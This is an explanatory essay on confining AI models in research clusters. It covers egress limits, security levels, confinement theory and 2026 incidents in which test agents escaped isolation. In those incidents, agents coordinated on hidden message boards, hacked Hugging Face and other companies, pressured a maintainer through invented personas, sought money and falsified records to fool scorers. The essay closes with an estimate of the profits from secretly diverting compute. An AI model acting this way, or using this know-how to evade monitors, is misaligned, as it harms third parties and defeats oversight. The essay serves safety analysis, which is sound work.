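Even a published result may have little practical effect. For a list of a million numbers, the ratio of n² to n^1.9992 is about 1.01, so the new 3SUM method would save roughly 1 percent of the steps, and its added complexity would probably outweigh that saving in practice. The method matters because other researchers can read it and build on it, as *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) did in the same month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reported that mathematicians who advise OpenAI said something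 similar about its 722 manuscripts, calling them "the beginning, not the completion".

If Claude had found the same algorithm in a sealed cluster, the algorithm would only be a file on a disk. Nobody outside would have read the proof, so people would still hold the old assumption and programs would run as before. Similarly, the 123 libraries are no safer until someone installs the repaired versions.

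An AI's thinking may have effects inside the lab, since its copies can use a faster algorithm in their own work or to train a successor. The AI can also save its results for later. In a month without an outside connection, it could find and confirm software flaws, make plans for several situations and develop a better way of learning. None of that does any harm during the month, but once a connection opened, the AI would have much less left to work out and the people watching it would have less time to notice what it was doing.

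## Checking what can leave the cluster

Egress is data leaving a network. A lab can restrict it by destination or volume, or remove the connection. Whether a restriction works depends on what it has to keep in. The weights in the example cluster take up 2 terabytes, while a research paper takes up about a megabyte, an email about 2 kilobytes, and an order to a bank even less. Because the weights are a billion times the size of an email, a volume limit that keeps them in the cluster for years may let the email out in a fraction of a second.

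Which machines the restriction covers also matters. When a model works as an agent, one set of machines holds the weights and produces text. If the text includes an action, such as running a program, other software usually passes it to a sandbox, a restricted virtual computer that carries it out. So a model can break out of its sandbox without its weights moving, and hundreds of employees can read what it writes even if it never breaks out.

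### Four ways to restrict egress

The mildest restriction allows connections only to approved destinations, such as the company's code servers and a library of software packages. It barely inconveniences researchers, though they have to wait when they need a new destination approved. But approved destinations have their own connections, so checking the list also requires checking what each destination can reach. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it let some sandboxes use a package service it hosted itself, and that its models still reached the internet that year.

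A volume limit caps how much data can leave the cluster, wherever it is going. Anthropic introduced such limits, which it calls egress bandwidth controls, for the systems that hold its weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the size of the weights helps the defender, because moving them creates a lot of traffic, which security systems can notice and block. Some limits only raise an alarm, so they help only if someone responds in time, while a cap built into the hardware holds even if nobody notices the attempt.

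Specialists disagree about how effective such caps would be and how much they would hinder legitimate work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with about thirty people from AI companies, the security industry and government. Some thought that limiting the output of systems with access to the weights would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm that work. Both groups could be right about different jobs. A cap wouldn't hinder a researcher who needs one number from an experiment, but one who needs to inspect billions of intermediate values may have to do so on the restricted side.

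A stricter design keeps the weights on separate machines from any program a model writes. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that train and run the most sensitive models. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and experiments that AI models conduct run elsewhere. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave.

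This hinders researchers more. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals give the user full access to the weights, which its stricter rules would forbid. Training one model at several sites also becomes very hard, because groups of chips must repeatedly exchange corrections to the weights. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that one exchange for a model with 671 billion weights involves about 1.3 terabytes. At 10 kilobytes a second, that exchange would take more than four years between two enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues would have staff move large amounts of data on encrypted drives, and they accept that training across several sites may be infeasible.

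The strictest option is an air gap, meaning no connection to any outside network. Information can then leave only with people, on paper, on approved drives or in their memory. Researchers lose online services and have to bring in every dataset and software update through a checkpoint. At its highest security level, RAND would even stop staff from plugging in an outside device to fix an urgent fault. The air-gapped network in the draft standard can still join several data centres and offices over encrypted links, so many employees could work inside it and read what the models produce.

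### The same limit applied to weights and to words

The time a file takes to leave the cluster is its size divided by the transfer rate. At 1 megabyte a second, 2 terabytes take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. At 10 kilobytes a second, they take a little over six years. The lowest rate in the table below is one RAND gives as an example for a server where researchers may run any code they like.

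| Limit on outgoing data | All the weights (2 TB) | Reduced weights (200 GB) | Text in one day | One email (2 KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB a second | 23 days | 2.3 days | 86 GB | 0.002 seconds |
| 10 KB a second | 6.3 years | 7.6 months | 864 MB | 0.2 seconds |
| 400 KB an hour | 571 years | 57 years | 9.6 MB | 18 seconds |

The column for reduced weights follows RAND's advice to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file. A model often still performs well when its numbers are stored less precisely, and part of a model may be dangerous without the rest. If copying the full file out of the cluster would take six years, an assessor should therefore assume that a damaging theft could take only months.

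Totals can mislead in the same way. RAND suggests that approved researchers might each get 1 gigabyte a month, with a hard limit of, for example, 50 accounts. One account would need more than 160 years to take 2 terabytes. All 50 together could take it in 40 months, or the reduced 200 gigabytes in four. The protection from a per-account limit therefore depends on how many accounts are allowed, and a limit on one connection doesn't restrict the others.

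Bandwidth limits restrict text much less. At about six bytes a word, a limit of 10 kilobytes a second, or 864 megabytes a day, lets out 144 million words a day. That is enough for everything 100 copies in the example cluster write, if each writes 50 tokens a second and each token takes two bytes. Even at 400 kilobytes an hour, 1.6 million words can leave each day. To make a single email take a year to send, the lab would have to limit the connection to about one byte every four hours, which would make it unusable.

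So a limit sized to protect weights does little to stop a message, a payment order or a research result. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's report on weights, deals with research results. It points out that some valuable research methods fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation, and that someone can pick them up from a glance at a screen. Its main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. At the higher security levels, it would restrict travel, remote work and ordinary communication between researchers, which shows how much a lab would have to give up to protect an idea as strictly as it can protect a file.

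Volume limits also depend on the model being much larger than the output that has to leave, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. A cluster that serves customers may not meet this condition. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 chips answering ordinary requests need to exchange about 1.4 megabytes of text a second. For 100,000 chips, that comes to almost 2 gigabytes a second, enough to carry the example weights in about 17 minutes. A lab can tightly cap the data leaving machines it uses only for research, but for machines that serve the public it has to rely more on restricting the kinds of data that may leave and on watching for unusual patterns.

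### Security levels and the protections in force

RAND grades protection from SL1 to SL5 according to the attacker that a system could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state hacking groups.
- SL5: most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

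Restrictions on egress tighten as the security level (SL) rises. At SL3, authorised staff can reach the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on output. At SL5, all weights except those being used to serve customers sit on a completely isolated network. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

These levels measure protection against theft of the weights, and RAND deliberately left out most other questions. A lab could reach SL4 and still let its models exchange unlimited email with the public. The draft SL5 standard covers more, including research secrets and model outputs. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, and expect defences against states to help against it too. They leave measures specific to such a model to later versions, and want labs to have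 the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Work on common rules was still under way in the summer of 2026, when the agenda for a workshop at the US standards agency, NIST (2026), listed separate talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework for securing AI data centres.

Anthropic says it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and that they include more than 100 new security controls. (ASL-3 is Anthropic's own grade, not RAND's SL3.) For example, an employee who needs access to the weights has to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Anthropic called its egress bandwidth controls "preliminary". It expected to lower the limits over time until an intruder would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed, and thought it might eventually have to move the weights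 to air-gapped networks.

The ASL-3 security standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and what Anthropic calls basic insiders. It leaves out states that specifically target the company, as well as sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. A model doing AI research may have similar access, so the standard gives little assurance about a misaligned model, even if Anthropic meets it in full. An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was more explicit, listing a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use" among the risks that the company's containment measures should address.

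OpenAI's more recent statement, from 26 August 2026, directly concerns research systems. The company said it had built more controls to keep its riskier work off the internet, designed so that a single break-in would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It was still introducing more isolated sandboxes. It also required automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models during training and tests that involve tools. Unlike a volume limit, this monitoring can in principle catch a harmful message of any length.

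The changes delayed OpenAI's training and research. OpenAI paused one kind of training on new models for two weeks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. At the end of August, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold, and some research was waiting for further upgrades. A policymaker who wants stricter isolation should expect labs to resist delays like these, especially if their competitors don't face them.

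Neither company's statement gives a rate, so outsiders can't do the division for a real lab. Neither company describes its whole research cluster as air-gapped. In a 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart noted that the labs' actual security levels were not publicly stated anywhere, so she gave her own estimate. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* disputes whether Anthropic meets its own standard. Outsiders can't resolve that dispute from published documents, and an assessor with access would need to see the settings and test them.

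### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied a simpler form of this problem long before there were capable models to contain. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to confine a program so that, while it runs, it can pass information only to its caller. For example, a customer who runs private accounts through a stranger's tax program wants the answer but does not want the stranger to learn what is in the accounts.

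Lampson's answer begins by listing the ways information could get out. Lecture slides by Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, sort these into three kinds. Legitimate channels are the program's declared outputs, storage channels include files, and covert channels are mechanisms that nobody meant to carry information, such as the machine's load. Even the bill for using the program belongs on the list, because the stranger sees it and its amount could depend on the accounts.

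Closing all of these channels is possible in principle but hurts performance. Steven Lipner argued in a 1975 reply that designers could close the legitimate and storage channels with little penalty. According to Purdue University slides on his paper, closing the covert ones seemed to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty". The more recent disagreement among RAND's specialists about output limits involves the same trade-off.

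With a research model, the declared output is a larger worry than covert channels. The tax program's customer knows in advance that the right output is a tax bill, and could check that nothing else comes out. Researchers want a model to write things they could not have specified, such as a new algorithm or an explanation of a failed experiment, so they can't run the same check. An AI that can already send employees pages of text gains relatively little from a covert channel that carries a few bits. Covert channels matter more when a lab has tightly restricted all the other channels.

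Lampson also saw that a customer whose data leaked would usually have no sign of it, because a program that passes data to a stranger can still give the customer the right answer. An absence of alarms is therefore weak evidence that nothing has left the cluster, unless someone has tested whether the alarms would have gone off.

### Leakproof worlds, oracles and the AI-box games

The philosopher David Chalmers applied the idea of confinement to minds that could try to escape. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report on one of his talks, lists his conditions: researchers should create the AI in a simulated world, let nothing inside reveal that the world is simulated, give the AI no information from outside, and go slowly. An AI that didn't know people existed would have no reason to manipulate them.

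A year later, Chalmers concluded in *The Singularity* that a perfectly leakproof simulation was unattainable. People have to observe the simulated world to get anything from it, and observing it lets information out. He thought a superintelligent AI that wanted to escape almost certainly would. Today's labs do not come close to meeting his conditions, because their models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and so start out knowing about people, computers and sandboxes.

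In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered a less extreme arrangement, an "oracle" AI that people confine and use only to answer questions. They discussed ways to control an oracle, including physical isolation, rules for the people who talk to it, resetting it so that it can't build on earlier conversations, and shaping its goals. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI with freedom to act, but could still be dangerous. People would want its answers so that they could act on them, and through those actions the oracle would affect the world.

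Yudkowsky tested whether a person could keep such an AI confined. In his AI-box games, which he began in 2002, he played the AI over text chat and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours and won by not letting the AI out. Yudkowsky could not offer real money or other rewards from outside the game. He won the first two games, against people who had said that no AI could persuade them. He later played three more for larger sums, winning one and losing two. He has never published what he said in the games.

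The games disprove the strong claim that nobody who had firmly decided to keep the AI in would ever let it out. They are very weak evidence of how often people would do so. There were only five games, nobody can study the missing conversations, and the gatekeepers were volunteers who weren't guarding anything dangerous. People might be more careful when the danger is real. But Yudkowsky is only human, had a few hours and couldn't try again if he failed, whereas an AI in a lab could talk to many people for months.

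The situation in a lab is also different. The gatekeeper faced one obvious decision and knew that the other player wanted to get out, whereas an employee who reads a model's report and acts on it may never feel that they are deciding whether to let anything out. This ordinary use of models' work already gives them some influence, whether or not they can persuade staff to do more.

### Whether a box can be both useful and safe

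Chalmers and the writers on oracle AIs both argue that a box with no output is useless and that any output is a channel to people. If they are right, no useful box can be completely sealed. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the smallest useful output would be.

A cluster that nothing can leave is useless, at least in the long run, because the lab benefits only if someone eventually takes something out. The dilemma is weaker for output, because some channels give an AI almost no way to misuse them.

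An output can be valuable and still give an AI very little power. Suppose people write down 372 theorems and ask the sealed copies to prove them. A proof checker inside the cluster, which people have verified separately, outputs only "proved" or "not proved" for each theorem, for a total of 372 bits, or 47 bytes. Mathematicians would learn that the proved theorems are true without reading anything the AI wrote. The copies could hide a proof they had found, but they couldn't ask for money, flatter anyone or slip a flaw into a program.

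But the mathematicians would lose much of what they wanted. The human authors were able to simplify and extend Claude's new algorithm for 3SUM only because they could read it. Software repairs are even harder to send through a narrow channel, because the repaired program itself has to leave the cluster and run on other people's machines.

A short answer can also have large effects. A single "yes" when asked whether a new model is safe to release might affect millions of users. The length of an answer matters less than who writes the possible answers and what happens next. If people choose ten acceptable designs and ask the AI to pick one, the worst it can do is pick the worst of the ten. If the AI proposes the designs itself, people have to find any problem it put in them.

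The draft SL5 standard shows how difficult it is to keep this influence small while doing useful research. To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or sending out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models would carry out. Both ideas work well against theft of the weights. But a plan is small and determines what all the other machines do, so the bandwidth cap has almost no effect on the output with the most influence. Removing the reasoning also leaves people outside the enclave with less information for judging the plan, unless monitors inside have already read the reasoning.

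The dilemma is therefore better understood as a trade-off than as proof that confinement must fail. The more freely a model can write, and the more directly people or machines act on what it writes, the more useful it is and the more it can do outside the box. Research clusters sit well towards the useful, less confined end, because labs build them to get new ideas, code and experimental plans. Labs can still restrict some kinds of work more tightly. For example, a model that searches for security flaws has less need to write freely to the whole company than one that helps draft its research papers.

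### Mistakes that make a cluster look sealed

An AI can affect the world outside the cluster even if its weights never leave. After an incident, a developer may report truthfully that nobody copied the weights, but copies running on the lab's own chips could still have sent messages, published code or used an account on an outside service. Keeping the weights inside is still a real protection because staff can stop every copy by turning off machines they control, though doing so doesn't reverse a payment or make a stolen password secret again.

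A model that has left its sandbox has not necessarily taken its weights, though people also make the mistake of assuming it has. The weights are usually stored on separate, better-protected machines, so reaching them takes further steps. An investigator should look for separate evidence of which networks the model reached, whether anyone or anything read the weights, and how much data left the machines that store them, because a finding about one does not establish the others.

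Written policies can also omit exceptions, so the assessor needs the list of exemptions as much as the limit. Anthropic's list of further work in 2025 included reducing exceptions to its controls and ways around them. Any large organisation accumulates these as people ask for temporary access and nobody withdraws it. If a lab caps most of its machines at 10 kilobytes a second but exempts one backup server that can send 1 gigabyte a second, 2 terabytes could leave through that server in 33 minutes.

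Planned controls are easy to mistake for working ones. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "had built" some controls and was "implementing" others. Only those already built could have stopped anything that day. Test results can also become outdated, because a control that held against last year's model may not hold against a more capable one. RAND recommends that labs working at SL4 try to remove their own weights, both by hand and with automated attempts. To find out whether messages could also get out, a lab would need a separate test that tries to send out a harmless file of a few kilobytes.

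## Learning from models that reached the internet in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, all disclosed that models under test had attacked real people or companies over the internet. Most of these attacks happened during cybersecurity tests, which measure how well a model can attack software. A typical test hides a short piece of text, called a flag, and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. These cases help show whether isolation holds against current models and what a model gains once it is outside.

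### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI traces the largest case to May 2026, when it was training several research models that it did not intend to release. On 12 May, an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on an internal service asking other agents for it. The next day, other agents began to find these notes and leave their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had internet access in runs that were supposed to have none.

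On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator access to the same internal service, and on 4 July their activity overloaded it. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The repairs wiped the message board. By the evening of 8 July, agents had set up a new one and were back on the internet.

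Over the next few days, the agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly, and on 11 July agents ran their own commands on the company's servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. In all, they ran code on 41 servers, took some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without yet knowing whose agents were responsible.

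Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained full administrator access to a cluster that supported the virtual machines in which agents' actions run. Having that access is different from deciding what the AI chips run. This activity set off the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it publicly the next day.

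### Pooling work for no gain in score

OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examined the message board and about 1,300 records of individual runs. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In the example cluster, 1,200 copies would be just over 1 percent of the total, close to the 1,000 copies in the secret diversion. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, but they spent much of their chip time on a joint project that nobody had assigned.

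The case also partly supports the assumption that copies of a model would work together. The agents divided up the work, and some held back when another agent asked them to wait. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results would help the others. However, they also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. A few refused to take part or acted to stop the transfer of private data, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in.

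Most of the activity came from agents that were stuck. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 are 22 percent of the test but were 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Many of the unsolved tasks were unintentionally impossible.

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think it was aimed more at learning how the scoring program worked, because many of the agents already had the right flag. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the agents could have submitted the flags immediately, and attacking Hugging Face did nothing to improve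 their scores.

### Four other disclosures

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the developers' filters against cyberattacks were switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the task. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's real maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

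*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that Anthropic found when it searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

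In the third incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

This incident also includes the clearest attempt to get money. To publish the package, Mythos 5 needed a registry account, which required an email address, which in turn required a paid phone number. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the model tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, but got no money. It then found a free email service, so the lack of money did not stop the attack.

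Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during tests run by Irregular and through internet access that was open by mistake. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that it stopped each time it identified the company as real. Kerns (2026) adds in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that it reportedly took no information. Meta has disclosed less. An error by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model broke into one outside service, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. WDBO noted that Meta told reporters it was still investigating and would publish a report.

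### How long it took people to notice

| Who ran or commissioned the test | Intended isolation | What the models reached | What they gained | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No open internet access, and agents kept apart | Hugging Face, a few other outside accounts, OpenAI's internal systems | Credentials, private data and code, temporary control of servers | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security monitoring | About 2 days for Hugging Face, 8 for OpenAI |
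| AISI | Internet on, AISI's other systems closed off | A public software project and people connected with it | A few accounts, but no approval for the code | AISI's security monitoring | Up to 3 days |
| Anthropic | No internet access | Outside organisations in four incidents | Credentials and live data, but no money | Anthropic, searching old records | About 3 months for the April case, 7 for one in January |
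| Google | No internet access | Three companies | Reportedly no information | Irregular told the labs in late July | 2 to 3 months |
| Meta | No internet access | One outside service | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The times for OpenAI and Hugging Face are measured from 11 July, when agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The first unintended internet access was on 26 May, 54 days before OpenAI raised the alarm that led to a full investigation.

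OpenAI had earlier chances to understand what was happening. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff followed a security alert to a test whose agents were using the message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, the people handling the overloaded service did not understand what the messages between agents meant. The monitoring tools had picked up signs of the problem, but nobody with the authority to stop the work had connected them.

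Chance also played a part in OpenAI's discovery of the attack. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and staff did not at first connect it with Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, the company might have learned of the attack only from Hugging Face's investigation, which had found the address of an OpenAI server.

Most of the other discoveries seem to have followed from that one alert. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to begin its search two days later. Anthropic found its three incidents within a day and told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it notified all the affected labs in late July. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed nothing. Anthropic's first search also missed the January incident, which staff found in August while gathering records for METR. A much wider search of 481 million records found no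 other case as serious. AISI, whose own monitoring had caught its incident, has also rechecked about 40,000 old test records, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Each of Anthropic's runs ended after about 10 to 34 hours of work, so a delay of months in discovery does not mean that a model was active for months. Late discovery matters most when something useful survives the run, such as a stolen password that still works or an account that a later copy of the model can find.

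Agents can also take many actions before anyone reacts. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the same pace, agents would take almost 150 more actions in those 30 minutes. AISI's staff ended all its runs within an hour of their alert.

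The companies expect their new monitoring to be faster. OpenAI says that its current system for reading models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitors before testing them on the old records. Anthropic found that its new live blocking system reliably caught behaviour like that seen in its own incidents, though a second set of monitors, which reads records afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the claim as true.

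Some records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of their recorded actions in at least 96 of the runs studied, or about 7 percent. The examples the researchers noticed were small trials meant to fool the scoring program, and they saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. They couldn't rule out more sophisticated falsification, which would be harder to detect.

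### What the failures of isolation have in common

The incidents at five organisations were not five separate isolation failures. AISI had not tried to keep its agents off the internet, and they made no attempt to break into its other systems. The cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta all involve Irregular, which told reporters that the Gemini incident had the same cause as those at other labs. Meta said that its case involved no escape from a sandbox, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

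Among the five, only OpenAI's agents overcame controls that were actually in place. That one case is still strong evidence, because they did it in May and again in July, days after staff had repaired the system. Isolation worked better elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company checked recent tests run inside its own sandboxes and found no model that had broken out to reach outside systems. The company did find misconfigured sandboxes that models had taken advantage of, but nothing outside was compromised.

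The list of cases has grown since. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites news reports that OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board and interfered with US government websites. It calls the 2026 incidents the first real-world series of "bounded" losses of control, events that could do great damage but that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost.

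Open connections that staff believed were closed matter at least as much to an assessor as clever escapes. Weak models can use them too, and the lab's written policy will describe the network as isolated. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet before the tests began could have revealed the problem. An assessor can ask to see the dated results of such a check.

### What the models gained and lost

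None of the five disclosures describes a model gaining lasting money, hardware or human allies. The agent ROME, which mined cryptocurrency during training, is a separate case. But the models at OpenAI temporarily gained the use of other people's hardware. They ran programs on Hugging Face's servers and used a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base for further attacks. Inside OpenAI, they created 22 administrator accounts.

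The models lost these gains once people responded. Hugging Face shut them out within about two days of the first command on its servers. OpenAI removed the administrator accounts in the first hours of 20 July and began to rebuild the affected systems. By 23 July, it believed it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but it found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July. An AI with control of the cluster would try to stop staff from taking these steps.

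The AIs did worse when they needed people or money. A maintainer rejected malicious code despite pressure from invented colleagues, and Mythos 5 could not pay for a phone number. This fits the sceptics' view that technical skill is not enough to get people and institutions to cooperate. But these were a few attempts by models with little time, and AISI warned that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on someone being careful.

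### How far the absence of lasting gains reassures

The models were trying to pass tests, and lasting money or servers would rarely have helped with that. Suppose a model in this position would try to keep such assets in one case out of twenty. Five independent cases would then produce no lasting gains about 77 percent of the time even if every attempt succeeded, and 100 percent of the time if every attempt failed. The absence of lasting gains is therefore only weak evidence that they are hard to get, favouring that view by a ratio of about 1.3 to 1. The attempts that did take place are stronger evidence, but there were few of them.

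Outside experts disagreed over whether the agent had gone "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the computer security professor Alan Woodward said that it had cheated at a task, not gone rogue. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair for behaviour so far outside what OpenAI intended, but he distinguished this from a model having malicious goals of its own. Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own incidents, no coordination between agents and no attempt to escape oversight.

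Lacking such goals did not make the models harmless. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational mistakes than alignment failures, since Claude had been told it was offline. By September, Anthropic had changed its view. When staff re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 record with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but usually kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The internal research model had stopped by itself, but it carried on in most re-runs, so it may have stopped by chance.

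A model seeking power might also behave differently after getting in. The agents at OpenAI posted openly about their progress, overloaded a service that many others used, and attacked systems that were likely to set off alarms. An AI that planned to keep what it gained would have reason to avoid all of this. Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs ended for reasons the investigators could not determine, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. An AI that controlled the cluster's schedule could have kept the agents running or started replacements. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because this was outside the scope of their investigation.

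However, the test conditions made attacks more likely than they would be in ordinary use. The testers assigned hacking tasks, many of which had no solution, and had removed safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI later found that giving a model the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate of attacks in these tests is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate in a lab's everyday work.

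Even safeguards that make attacks a hundred times rarer may not be enough for a research cluster. If they cut the share of copies that would attack from one in ten to one in a thousand, about 100 of the example cluster's 100,000 copies would still attack. The safeguards would also have to stop those copies from spreading what they learned. At OpenAI, one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, and hundreds of others joined in after a second agent reproduced the method and posted the result.

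## Estimating how much money cluster time could bring in

During Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 looked for the few dollars it needed to pay for a phone number and found none. An AI that wanted its own servers, or people to work for it, would need millions, and chip time is the most valuable thing it could offer in exchange. It might sell the time itself, sell its copies' work, trade on markets or steal. It might also leave the money with the lab and advise the lab on how to spend it.

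### What an hour on a chip is worth

Cloud companies rent out AI chips, so an hour on one has a market price. At a round $2 an hour, a year (8,760 hours) on the example cluster's 100,000 chips would be worth $1.75 billion. The going rate is now higher. The H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, rented for $2.74 an hour in actual deals in mid-October 2026, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Newer chips cost several times as much to rent. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied price of a B200 at $9.52 an hour.

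| Price per chip-hour | Whole cluster, one year | 1% of it, one year | 1% of it, 30 days | Whole cluster, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.75 billion | $17.5 million | $1.4 million | $200,000 |
| $2.74 (H100) | $2.4 billion | $24 million | $2.0 million | $274,000 |
| $9.52 (B200) | $8.3 billion | $83 million | $6.9 million | $952,000 |

At the H100 price, which the rest of the arithmetic uses, secretly diverting 1 percent of the cluster for thirty days is worth about $2 million, while openly seizing all of it for an hour is worth about $274,000.

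An established company can charge these prices, but an AI selling stolen time would probably have to accept less. The current GPU shortage would help it. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and that chips for rent without a long contract had sold out. Buyers who struggle to find chips may ask fewer questions. But they would still have to get their programs and data into the cluster and their results out, despite any limits the lab has set on its network.

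Small sales would be hard to detect. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips in 54 days. At that rate, the example cluster would have about 17 faults a day, so ten missing chips might look like ordinary breakdowns. Renting out ten chips for a year would bring in $240,000.

To earn $24 million a year, the AI would have to rent out 1,000 chips around the clock. Most customers for that many chips are companies, which want a contract, invoices and a supplier they can call when something breaks. Their banks will want to know who they are paying. The AI could split the chips among a hundred small customers instead, but then it would have to maintain a hundred accounts, and any of those customers might complain. The business would take in $2 million a month, and American banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more.

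### Mining cryptocurrency

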